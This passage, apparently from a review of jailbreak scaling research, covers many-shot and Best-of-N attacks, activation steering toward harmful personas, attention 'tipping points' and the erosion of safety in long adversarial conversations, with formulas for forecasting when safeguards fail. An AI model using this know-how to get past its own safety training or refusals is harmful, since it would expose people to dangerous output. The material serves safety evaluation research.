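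The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, −3 means about 5%, and +3 means about 95%. Under Bayes' rule, the log-odds after seeing the evidence equal the log-odds before it plus the weight of the evidence.

The starting value, b, describes the model before it has seen any demonstrations. For traits that safety training suppresses, b is well below zero. Each demonstration of the trait then counts as evidence for the target. For an ideal Bayesian reasoner, N equally informative demonstrations would weigh N times as much as one. But the many-shot experiments had found a power law, in which later demonstrations add less than early ones. Bigelow and colleagues therefore multiply the evidence by a discount of N^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, so the total grows as N^(1−α). If γ is the strength of the evidence, the log-odds are

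L(N) = b + γ · N^(1−α)

and the probability of the bad answer follows a logistic curve:

P(N) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L(N)))

The addition and the S shape follow from Bayes' rule, but Bigelow and colleagues chose the discount to match earlier data.

The switch point N* is the number of demonstrations at which the log-odds reach zero, so that the two concepts are equally likely. Setting L(N) = 0 and solving for N gives

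N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b = −6, γ = 0.75 and α = 0.5. The log-odds are then −6 + 0.75·√N, and N* is (6/0.75)², or 64.

| Demonstrations | Log-odds | Probability of the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −4.5 | 1% |
| 16 | −3 | 5% |
| 36 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 64 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 144 | 3 | 95% |
| 256 | 6 | 99.8% |

The seemingly sudden change from 5% to 95% takes a ninefold increase in demonstrations, from 16 to 144. No single demonstration adds more than about 1.2 percentage points. The probability passes 50% at 64 demonstrations, but nothing else special happens there.

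If the theory is right, safety training that only increases the model's initial resistance makes failure both later and more abrupt, and mild tests give less warning of it. Suppose training doubles that resistance, from b = −6 to b = −12. N* rises from 64 to 256, but the probability of failure now goes from 5% at 144 demonstrations to 95% at 400, a less than threefold increase in the number of demonstrations. In the standard S-shaped curve, the slope h at the midpoint is (1 − α) times the size of b, so it doubles from 3 to 6. A test with 64 demonstrations would find about one failure in 400 runs, instead of one in two.

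By contrast, training that stops demonstrations from counting as evidence sets γ to zero, so there is no switch point at any dose. Ackerman and Panickssery's retrained Llama model came close to this over the range they tested.

### Steering as a shift of the curve

Bigelow and colleagues also changed the model's starting point directly through activation steering, which adds a vector to the network's internal activity as it runs. To find the vector, they took the average activity at one layer for answers that matched a persona and subtracted the average for answers that did not. They then added m times this vector, with a negative m pushing the model away from the persona.

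If the network represents a persona as a direction in its internal activity, steering should change the log-odds by the same amount, a·m, whatever the prompt contains. The full formula is then

L(N, m) = a·m + b + γ · N^(1−α)

and the switch point becomes

N*(m) = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

In the example with b = −6, steering that adds 1.5 to the log-odds lowers N* from 64 demonstrations to 36, and steering that adds 3 lowers it to 16. Steering that subtracts 3 raises it to 144. At a fixed 64 demonstrations, changing the steering from −3 to +3 raises the failure rate from 5% to 95%. Bigelow and colleagues therefore describe N* as a boundary between two phases. Near the boundary, a small change in either the prompt or the steering can greatly change the model's behavior.

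They tested the formula on three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) with five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether the model would say a certain statement, with a yes or no answer, so they could read the answer's probability directly from the model. They used 25 different numbers of demonstrations between 0 and 128 and 29 steering strengths, and averaged over 100 randomly drawn prompts for each combination. That gave 725 averages for each model and persona, which they fitted with four parameters (a, b, γ and α).

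To check the fit, they repeatedly left out a few neighboring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the missing results. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was about 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. For the switch points, it was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. The larger Llama 3.1 70B also gave 0.98, though it took on the personas after only a few demonstrations. The formula did well on a task with no persona, in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for the sentiment of financial news (0.96), and somewhat less well on traits that models already favor, such as an interest in science (0.87).

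This is impressive for a formula with four constants, but the test is easier than it sounds. Bigelow and colleagues held out steering strengths when fitting the formula, but every fit still included all the demonstration counts from 0 to 128. They showed that the formula can fill a gap between measured strengths, but not that it can predict the result at 128 demonstrations from measurements up to 16, which is what a safety tester would want. Many of the 725 averages also lie on the plateau near 100%, where almost any S-shaped formula would do well.

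The steering half of the theory has narrower support. Steering worked best at one layer in each model, and it had no clear effect in another small model, phi-4-mini. Very strong steering pushed the answers toward 50%, which is chance, but the formula predicts near certainty.

### From yes/no personas to refusals

Answering a yes/no question about personality is very different from refusing a request. The four constants also describe averages over 100 prompts, and Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that the formula fits averages better than raw data. Those averages can hide differences between requests, which seems to be a problem for applying the formula to real refusal data.

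Under the formula, each doubling of the number of demonstrations should raise the log-odds of failure by more than the doubling before it. But in the original many-shot study, Claude 2.0's log-odds of failure rose less between 64 and 128 demonstrations than between 32 and 64, in all four categories of harmful request. The most likely reason is that requests within a category had different starting points, so the easy ones failed first. The theory could still hold for each request, but one value of b can't describe a whole benchmark.

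The GPT-5.4 results of Zhang and colleagues fit better. With α set to 0.5, and b and γ set from the failure rates at 0 and 12 demonstrations, the formula predicts 28% at 4 demonstrations and 38% at 8. The measured rates were 29% and 36%. A formula that counts every demonstration equally predicts 19% and 31%. This mildly supports discounting later demonstrations, but the comparison uses only two data points and a guessed α, and 12 demonstrations are too few to show how the curve ends.

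The belief-dynamics formula and the power law make different predictions when there are many demonstrations. Under a power law with no floor, multiplying the number of demonstrations by 16 always cuts the negative log-likelihood of the bad answer by the same proportion. Under the belief-dynamics formula, in the example with b = −6, going from 1 demonstration to 16 cuts it by 42%, and going from 16 to 256 cuts it by 99.9%. Measuring log-probabilities at large numbers of demonstrations could therefore distinguish the two, at least on yes/no questions.

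To test the theory convincingly on a frontier model, the developer would measure the log-odds of compliance for individual requests at, say, 0 to 32 demonstrations, fit the constants for each request, and record the predicted N* before testing higher doses. If most requests then crossed 50% near the predicted dose, even when it was several hundred demonstrations, the theory would have passed a hard test and would be very useful. The theory would not pass if the model's failure rate leveled off well short of 100%, or if it rose and then fell as the prompt grew, as Kim and colleagues saw on some smaller models. It also would not pass if individual requests went from nearly 0% to nearly 100% within a few demonstrations when the constants implied a slow climb.

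Prompts that mix demonstrations of refusal and compliance would provide another test. The theory predicts that a demonstration of refusal cancels a demonstration of compliance. The persona experiments could not test this prediction because all their demonstrations pointed the same way.

### An answer that turns bad partway through

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, study a different kind of failure, in which a model starts an answer well and then goes wrong without further input from the user. The dose here is the amount of text the model has written since the prompt, whereas in physics-based models of repeated sampling it is the number of attempts. They first derived a formula for the moment of failure in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025) and have extended it in a series of papers since.

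The formula describes an attention head, the component of a language model that determines how much each earlier piece of text influences the next one. The head represents each piece as a vector, a list of numbers. It compares two vectors by their dot product, which is larger the longer they are and the more closely they point in the same direction. Johnson and Huo sort text into three types: the prompt (A), desirable output (B) and undesirable output (D). The simplified head then repeats three steps:

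1. It compares the latest piece of text with everything so far and turns the dot products into weights that add up to 1.
2. It uses the weights to average all the vectors into one, which Johnson and Huo liken to a compass needle.
3. It writes whichever type of text has the largest dot product with that average.

Suppose the prompt matches B better than D, so the head writes B. The average moves toward B, and one would expect more B to follow indefinitely. But if B's vector has a larger dot product with D than with itself, every B that the head writes makes D a stronger candidate. Eventually D wins. The number of B's before that happens is

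n* = [(A·B − A·D) / (B·D − B·B)] × e^(A·B − B·B)

rounded up to a whole number. The top of the fraction is the prompt's preference for good output, and the bottom is the push toward bad output from each good piece already written. The exponential term corrects for the unequal attention that the prompt and the output receive.

Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, give an example with short vectors. The prompt favors B by 0.143, and each B in the output favors D by 0.038. Dividing the first number by the second and multiplying by the exponential, 0.70, gives about 2.6, so the head outputs B three times and D from then on.

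The signs of the two differences determine which of three things happens.

| The prompt | The good output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Matches D better than B | Either | The answer is bad from the start |
| Matches B better than D | Matches D better than itself | The answer turns bad after n* good pieces |
| Matches B better than D | Matches itself better than D | The answer never turns bad |

This switch is more sudden than the one in the belief-dynamics model. If the model always picks the highest-scoring text, the hazard is zero until n* and then one. Johnson and Huo expect random sampling to broaden the transition without removing it.

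However, for a delayed switch to happen, the vector for bad output must be longer than the vector for good output, because a vector's dot product with another vector of the same length or shorter can't exceed its dot product with itself. If all the vectors in a model had the same length, its answers could be bad from the start, but they could not turn bad after a delay.

Pressure from a user enters the formula through the prompt. The earlier conversation contributes to the numerator, so text that leans toward D makes the switch happen sooner and text that leans toward B delays it. Unrelated text has no effect, which led Johnson and Huo to conclude that saying "please" to a model makes no difference. By the same reasoning, thousands of words of irrelevant padding would make no difference either. They also show GPT-2, a small model from 2019, giving good or bad answers about vaccines depending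 on what the user had already asked about the shape of the Earth. These examples illustrate the idea, but they don't show how n* falls as the pressure rises.

### Eighteen cases on small models

Johnson and Huo (2026) ran the first test on a range of real models in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*. They used six models with 124 to 410 million parameters, two versions each of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT. They asked each model whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. These three loaded questions gave 18 combinations of model and prompt. They also used a factual question as a control. To locate good and bad output in each model, they averaged the internal vectors of six sample phrases of each kind.

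The formula correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 16 of the 18 cases, or in 15 of 16 after Johnson and Huo excluded two cases close to the boundary. But 13 of the 18 switches were immediate, so always guessing "immediate" would have been right 13 times. A guesser with a 72% chance of being right each time would get at least 16 of 18 right about once in eleven tries. Johnson and Huo report much stronger statistics because they compare the formula with a coin toss.

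Another reason the 13 immediate cases are weak evidence is that their predictions and observations are practically the same measurement. To make a prediction, Johnson and Huo let the model write one token and check whether its internal state then matches D better than B. To find the actual switch, they look for the first token at which the internal state passes the same check. That leaves five delayed cases to test the formula itself, and the score records only that they were delayed, not how close the predicted n* was to the actual switch.

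In a separate check, Claude labeled 704 sentences of the models' output as good or bad. Its labels agreed with the internal measure in 16 of the 18 cases, so the measure does track something in the text. However, off-topic and garbled sentences counted as bad along with false and harmful ones, and models this small soon wander off topic or repeat themselves whatever the question. Both disagreements involved negation. The internal measure classed "The Earth is not flat" as a claim that the Earth is flat. This could be a serious problem for refusals, because a refusal often names what the model is declining to do.

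Later papers extend the theory to larger networks. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, add Pythia 12B, which brings the score to 19 of 21. They also ran a full transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model, with 50 sets of random weights. It switched in every run, usually at step 5, whereas the simple formula gives step 4. The added components evidently don't destroy the effect, but random weights can't show whether trained models fail this way. Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, derive a version for any number of layers. Extra layers delay the switch because each one mixes some of the prompt back in, though in their simplified network the delay soon stops growing as layers are added. They acknowledge that the mechanism does not cover every kind of failure.

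None of the seven models was trained to refuse. Johnson and Huo argue that safety training changes the vectors but leaves the competition between them in place, so some new prompt can always bring the switch back. That may be so, but a developer would need to know how often such prompts occur and how hard they are to find, and the formula alone doesn't give either.

Their main evidence from people's use of chatbots is a Stanford collection of 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who had come to harm. A reply was more likely to be undesirable when undesirable content made up a larger share of the conversation before it. The length of the conversation made almost no difference. Both the attention formula and the belief-dynamics model, in which earlier bad answers are evidence for more of them, predict this pattern. It could also arise without either mechanism if some conversations are more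 prone to bad replies than others.

In October 2026 the journal *Patterns* published a version of the theory, and Live Science's *Physicists develop early warning system* reported that the formula could predict when certain chatbots will "go rogue". Testing that on a frontier model would require access to its internal activity. The developer would compute vectors for refusing and for complying, then record a predicted n* for several hundred prompts before the model answered any of them. The theory would gain support if answers predicted to turn bad after 3, 10 or 30 sentences did so at about those points. Its predictions would also have to be more accurate than the best constant guess, which for a well-trained model is "never". If most answers that turned bad partway through came from prompts for which the formula rules out a switch, the theory would be wrong about the failures that matter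 to safety, even if it describes GPT-2 well.

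## Repeated independent attempts and their success curves

Each demonstration in a prompt changes the probability of a bad answer, but repeating the request in new conversations doesn't. The share of requests that have produced at least one bad answer still rises with the number of attempts.

If a model has the same chance p of failing on each independent attempt at a request, its chance of failing at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, without any attack. None of their three judging methods found a failure when they asked each request once, but when they collected 100 answers per request, a judging model found at least one unsafe answer for half of the requests. If all 50 requests had the same chance of failure, 0.7% per attempt would explain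 this result, and asking each request once would produce no failures about seven times in ten.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 safe answers. Nguyen and colleagues found incoherent and off-topic text among the 100 answers. A cruder method, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a failure, gave a failure rate of 100% instead of 50%.

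Repeated independent attempts can only produce a gradual rise in the cumulative failure rate when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic axis. For one request with a small constant chance of failure, going from a 10% to a 90% cumulative failure rate takes about 22 times as many attempts, whatever that chance is. This corresponds to a slope h of about 1.4 in the standard S-shaped formula. A mixture of easy and hard requests gives a gentler curve, because the model fails early on the easy ones and late on the hard ones. If the curve for a whole set of requests climbs from 10% to 90% over a fivefold increase in attempts, the attempts were not independent with fixed chances of success. For example, the attacker may have learned from earlier refusals or saved stronger attacks for later.

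### Best-of-N and its power law

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) made the number of attempts a standard measure of adversarial pressure in jailbreak research. The attack makes small random changes to the spelling and capitalization of a request, sends it, and repeats with new changes until the model gives a harmful answer or the attempts run out. The researchers tested 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set that the many-shot researchers had also used, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. People reviewed every answer that the automated judge flagged.

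Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording. The attack succeeded on 41% of them within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. For GPT-4o, the figure at 10,000 was 89%. Across many models, and for image and audio versions of the attack as well as text, the results roughly followed

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

where a and b are constants for each model and type of input. A law through the two Claude figures has a b of about 0.28, so every tenfold increase in attempts cuts −log(ASR) by about half. It gives an ASR of 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000.

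The formula has the same form as the law for many-shot jailbreaking but describes something different. Anil and colleagues measured how demonstrations changed the probability of a particular answer. With repeated attempts, the success rate can follow a power law while the probability of a harmful answer to each request stays constant. An attacker can also combine the two methods. Hughes and colleagues placed 100 demonstrations before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The demonstrations alone achieved an ASR of 6.3%, but with them Best-of-N needed 274 attempts to reach an ASR of 74%, instead of about 6,000. This is consistent with demonstrations raising the chance of failure at each attempt. If they multiply every small chance by 20, the attacker needs about a twentieth as many attempts.

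The law, fitted to the first 1,000 attempts, also predicted the ASR after 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended with a high ASR. The curve for GPT-4o was already bending away from the straight line because the attack was succeeding faster than the law predicted.

Repeating a request is much less effective without the random changes. After 500 text attempts, the ASR was 3.5 to 22 times as high with the changes as without them, depending on the model. At temperature zero, where a model nearly always picks the likeliest next word, repeating the plain request hardly helped. But when Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts again at a temperature of 1, the prompts worked only about 30% of the time.

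Tests that count attempts need to define an "attempt". Suppose that half of the altered wordings of a request have a 20% chance of success on each attempt and the other half have none. If each of ten attempts uses a new, randomly chosen wording, at least one succeeds 65% of the time, because each attempt has an average chance of 10%. If all ten use the same randomly chosen wording, at least one succeeds only 45% of the time, because half of the wordings never work. Two tests that both report ten attempts per request can therefore have applied different amounts of adversarial pressure.

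### How averaging produces a power law

If a request has the same chance p of failing on every attempt, the share of runs in which it survives N attempts is (1 − p)ᴺ. This share declines exponentially, much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a benchmark made up of such requests can still follow a power law as a whole because the requests differ in difficulty.

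One request might have a 10% chance of failing at each attempt, and another a 0.1% chance.

| Attempts | Easier request | Harder request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The average success curve rises quickly to about 50%, slows down, and then rises again. The hazard, which is the chance that an attempt succeeds when all earlier ones have failed, falls from 5% at the first attempt to about 0.1% by the hundredth, because nearly all the requests that have not yet succeeded by then are of the harder kind. Vaupel and Yashin described the same sorting effect for released prisoners.

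With more requests of intermediate difficulty, the steps blend into a smooth curve. Suppose each request has a fixed chance p of succeeding on any one attempt, and p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests. The chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴺ for a single request, and its average over all requests is exactly 1/(N + 1). All attempts therefore fail for 10% of requests after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. The chance falls exponentially with N for each request, but the average follows a power law with an exponent of 1.

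The general result depends only on the hardest requests. After a large number N of attempts, the requests that have never succeeded are mostly those whose chance of success per attempt is below about 1/N. If the share of requests with a chance below p is proportional to pᵇ when p is small, the share below 1/N is proportional to N^(−b), and so is the share that has never succeeded. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under mild technical conditions, the converse, that a power law in the average requires this distribution of very small chances. Hughes's −log(ASR) follows the same law because it is close to 1 − ASR, the share that has never succeeded, when the ASR is near 100%.

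The explanation was checked against the Best-of-N data. Success rates on individual requests followed exponential curves, which is almost guaranteed when attempts are independent. Llama 3 8B, the exception among the models, provides better evidence. Its attack success rate (ASR) rose faster than any power law, and it was also the model that was jailbroken on all 159 requests within the permitted attempts. It had no group of very hard requests to slow the rise in its average success rate.

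Psychologists had met the same problem in studies of learning and memory. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* describes a reanalysis of 24 experiments on learning skills, in which an exponential curve fitted more than 80% of individual learners better than a power law, although the power law fitted better when the learners' data were averaged. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derives a similar law for language models repeatedly attempting math and coding problems.

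The exponent b therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the model. A tester could change it by removing the hardest 20 requests from a benchmark, without changing the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulties. Some requests seem to take more attempts on most models. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts needed and found that the rankings for different models typically correlated at 0.6 to 0.8.

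### Forecasts from a small number of attempts

If the spread of difficulty determines the curve, a forecaster should estimate that spread instead of extending a line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems with fitting a line to log-log data. The points are not independent because they all reuse the same attempts, and some are much less certain than others. The early part of the curve may also have a different slope from the part being forecast.

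Both they and Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assume that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The parameter α describes how the chances thin out near zero, and it becomes the exponent of the power law:

1 − ASR(N) ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

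Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. The term in brackets is a constant for any given attack, model and judge, so a forecaster who has measured the ASR at n attempts can do without it:

1 − ASR(N) ≈ (1 − ASR(n)) · (n/N)^α

Suppose attacks have succeeded on 60% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.3. The remaining 40% roughly halves with each tenfold increase in attempts, since 10^0.3 is about 2. The forecast ASR is then 80% at 1,000 attempts and 90% at 10,000.

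Feng and colleagues tested the Beta method on the 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true chance, was off by 12 points because it assigns zero chance of success to any request whose first 100 attempts all failed. Against GPT-4.1 mini, for example, random spelling changes had succeeded on 93% of requests by 1,000 attempts, according to one judge. The simpler method predicted 77% and the Beta method predicted 89%.

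The experiment also showed that a test with only one attempt can misidentify the more dangerous attack. On GPT-4.1 mini, the random spelling changes did worse than a trained attack on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the spelling changes had a success rate of 93%, compared with 75% for the trained attack. The trained attack did better on easy requests, but there were more hard requests on which it almost never succeeded.

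Kazdan and colleagues recommend using most of the attempts on the hardest requests, because an easy request will almost certainly have succeeded by the thousandth attempt whether its chance per attempt is 25% or 75%. They also state that all these forecasts assume attempts are independent and have a fixed chance of success. This assumption excludes attackers who rewrite their prompts in response to refusals, and it would also fail if a provider noticed the repeated attempts and blocked the account.

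### The dispute over many attempts

Researchers disagree about what happens to the last survivors. In Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, the decline changes from a power law to an exponential when the attack is strong enough. They compared plain requests with requests that carried an optimized string of adversarial text, which they call prompt injection. Their formula for the surviving share is

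1 − ASR(N) ≈ c · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN)

The constant c sets the height of the curve, and the exponent ν has the same role as α in the Beta law. The new constant μ depends on how safe the safest requests are. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the curve is a power law. If even the safest request has a minimum chance of failing, μ is positive and the exponential eventually dominates.

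Even a small μ greatly reduces the share of requests that remain unbroken after many attempts. With c = 1 and ν = 0.5, a pure power law leaves 1% of requests unbroken after 10,000 attempts. If the minimum chance of success per attempt is one in a thousand, μ is about 0.001, and that share falls below one in a million.

Halder and colleagues report that models from the Llama and OLMo families follow power laws without injection, and that strong injection adds the exponential. Under attack, Llama 3.2 3B departed clearly from a power law, while a stronger model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 did not. They conclude that the form of the law depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. They also derive both forms from a simplified physical model of text generation, in which an injection shifts probability toward unsafe answers.

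Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the fixed exponent and the meaning of the crossover. Biroli models the requests' chances of success as log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Very small chances are then rarer than under any power law. The surviving share still looks nearly straight on log-log axes over a short range, but its slope steepens slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N.

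| Work | Assumption about the smallest chances | Surviving share after many attempts | Models and requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | They thin out toward zero as a power | Power law with a fixed exponent | GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B; 159 requests, 1,000 attempts |
| Halder and colleagues | Under a strong attack, none is below a minimum | Power law multiplied by an exponential | Llama and OLMo models and GPT-Turbo-4.5; AdvBench and other request sets |
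| Biroli | They thin out faster than any power | Power law whose exponent keeps rising | Long runs on two Qwen2.5 models; 400 requests, 10,000 attempts |

### The evidence for a drifting exponent

Biroli fitted a five-parameter version of the theory to five open models, but tested the forecast to 10,000 attempts on only two, the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5. The attack added random noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the model, which requires access to the model's internals. A smaller test with random spelling changes gave curves of the same form.

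The slopes for the 7-billion-parameter model kept rising. These figures use labels from the HarmBench classifier, the stricter of the two automated judges.

| Attempts | Measured exponent | Exponent predicted by Biroli's law |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Under a Beta law, the exponent also rises at first but should then level off at α, within a few dozen attempts for the parameters that Feng and colleagues usually found. Here it was still rising after 3,000 attempts. Beyond 100 attempts, Biroli's forecasts of the surviving share were typically off by a factor of 1.04 for the smaller model and 1.07 for the larger one, while those from a fitted Beta law were off by factors of 1.5 and 1.7.

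However, the forecast used 30,000 answers per request (300 to each of 100 noisy versions), three times as many as in the run it predicted. The result supports the shape of the law but doesn't show that a tester could save money by using the law. The Beta method made its forecasts from only 100 answers per request.

The earlier results are also consistent with a rising exponent, since forecasts that assume a fixed exponent would then be too low. Of the 12 forecasts that Feng and colleagues made for 1,000 attempts, nine were too low and two were too high. Hughes and colleagues had also underestimated the models with the highest final success rates. However, most of the errors in the 12 forecasts were small, and the Beta law remains a good approximation over a tenfold extrapolation. Under the more lenient judge, the two laws did about equally well on the smaller Qwen model up to 300 attempts.

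Biroli's fits also suggest that safety training makes the population curve more gradual. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before instruction training, the typical chance of failure per attempt was about 49%, and most requests were between 35% and 67%. After instruction training, the typical chance was about 1%, and most requests were between 0.2% and 7%, a much wider spread in relative terms. These percentages are too high because they come from the more lenient judge, which counted many harmless answers as failures. For the same typical chance, a wider spread makes a model less safe against a few attempts but safer against a very large number, because the hardest requests take more attempts to succeed.

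### Whether the exponential crossover is real

A benchmark contains a finite number of requests, so one of them is the hardest. Once the others have almost certainly failed, the surviving share depends on that one request and declines exponentially. In the two-request example, the average surviving share is practically ½ × 0.999ᴺ after about a hundred attempts.

Biroli argues that this could explain the crossover Halder and colleagues reported. It would also explain why the crossover appeared under a strong attack and on a weaker model. Both raise the chance of failure on the hardest request, so the crossover occurs within the number of attempts the researchers made. For a stronger model, the crossover might take more attempts to appear.

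The two explanations predict different results on larger benchmarks. If every request has a minimum chance of failing, the crossover should stay at about the same number of attempts as testers add requests. If the crossover comes from the hardest request in the set, it should occur after more attempts, because a larger set will usually contain a harder request. When Biroli took random subsets of the 400 requests, the crossover occurred after more attempts as the subsets grew. But the attacks differed from those Halder and colleagues used, so the result shows that a finite benchmark can produce a crossover without establishing that this is what happened in their data.

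The judge may be a bigger problem for both sides. If a judge wrongly flags a share ε of safe answers to every request, no request can appear to have a failure chance below ε. This creates the minimum in Halder and colleagues' formula, even for a model that never gives a harmful answer. Their judge was Mistral 7B, a small model, and the injected strings may well produce odd text that is hard to classify.

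In Biroli's data, the smaller Qwen model reached its crossover at about 100 attempts under the more lenient judge. A blind manual check found that only two of 97 answers to the 20 hardest requests that only this judge had flagged were harmful. The crossover therefore mostly reflected the judge's mistakes on a few requests. Under the HarmBench classifier, the model did not reach a crossover within 10,000 attempts, and the fitted law predicts one at around 20,000. People agreed with 79% of the HarmBench classifier's flags and 14% of the lenient judge's.

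The evidence so far favors a drifting exponent over a fixed one, at least for these two small models, but the crossover is less certain. To settle it, researchers could run the strong injections of Halder and colleagues on several thousand requests, with 10,000 or more attempts at each, and have people check the flagged answers to the hardest requests. This would show whether the crossover moves as they add requests, and whether the exponent levels off before the crossover.

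Even that experiment could not show that a request would never succeed. According to the HarmBench classifier, 25 of the 400 requests never succeeded against the larger Qwen model in 10,000 attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from zero to about 3 in 10,000 for each of them. The Beta and log-normal laws assume that every request has some chance of succeeding, so they predict that all of them will succeed given enough attempts. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* instead allows for a ceiling below 100%, and *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits a curve that levels off as the attacker uses more computing power. Hughes and colleagues wrote that Best-of-N might eventually succeed on any request, but extrapolating a power law can't establish this, because the answer depends on requests with no recorded successes.

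## Refusal in long conversations with a persistent user

In a long conversation, a model's chance of refusing can change from turn to turn because it generates each reply from the whole conversation so far. An attacker who instead opens a new conversation for every attempt faces the same starting conditions each time.

Most tests of this effect last three to ten turns. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models over as many as 51 replies: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. Each model received two harmful requests, one for medical advice that should come from a clinician and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and Llama Guard 4, an automatic safety classifier, labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

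### From the first reply to the fifty-first

Salmani and Lewis count depth in messages. The opening request is depth 0, the model's replies have odd depths, and the simulated user's messages have even ones, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first.

For short conversations, they built complete trees. The model wrote two replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two answers to each, and both sides kept branching until depth 11. Each tree contained 2¹¹, or 2,048, conversations, and they built ten trees for each combination of model and request. The number of branches doubles with every message, which makes a complete tree to depth 101 infeasible, so for long conversations they sampled 2,500 unbranched ones per combination.

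| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply | Safe at fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The share of safe replies starts to fall at about depth 3 or 4, around the second or third reply. Averaged over the six rows, it falls by about 9 percentage points per reply up to the sixth reply, and by about 0.4 points per reply after that. The decline also slows when measured per doubling of the number of replies, from about 18 points to about 6.

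Each figure gives the share of safe replies at one depth, regardless of what happened earlier in the conversation. The decline therefore can't come from having more chances to fail, so unsafe replies must have become more likely as the conversation went on.

The starting points are less certain than the decline. Each tree has only two first replies, so "100%" in the short conversations means 20 safe replies out of 20, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. Each combination has more than 20,000 sixth replies, but all those in one tree descend from the same two first replies, so they carry much less information than the same number of independent replies would.

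### What the averages hide

When half the replies at a given turn are unsafe, half the conversations may have become permanently unsafe, or every conversation may be switching between refusal and compliance. Suppose the shares of safe replies at the first six turns are 100%, 95%, 85%, 75%, 65% and 55%. If conversations never recover after an unsafe reply, 45% of them have failed by the sixth turn. If the safety of each reply is independent of the earlier ones, 78% have failed at least once by then.

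If the model switches from refusing to complying once in each conversation, the average changes gradually because the switch comes at different points in different conversations. If the model instead wavers between refusing and complying, a user who has just been refused may only need to ask again. Salmani and Lewis publish rates that don't distinguish these patterns, and they withhold the conversations to prevent misuse. They recommend that future evaluations measure the time to the first unsafe reply and the recovery after partial compliance, which would distinguish them.

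### Milder messages and less safe replies

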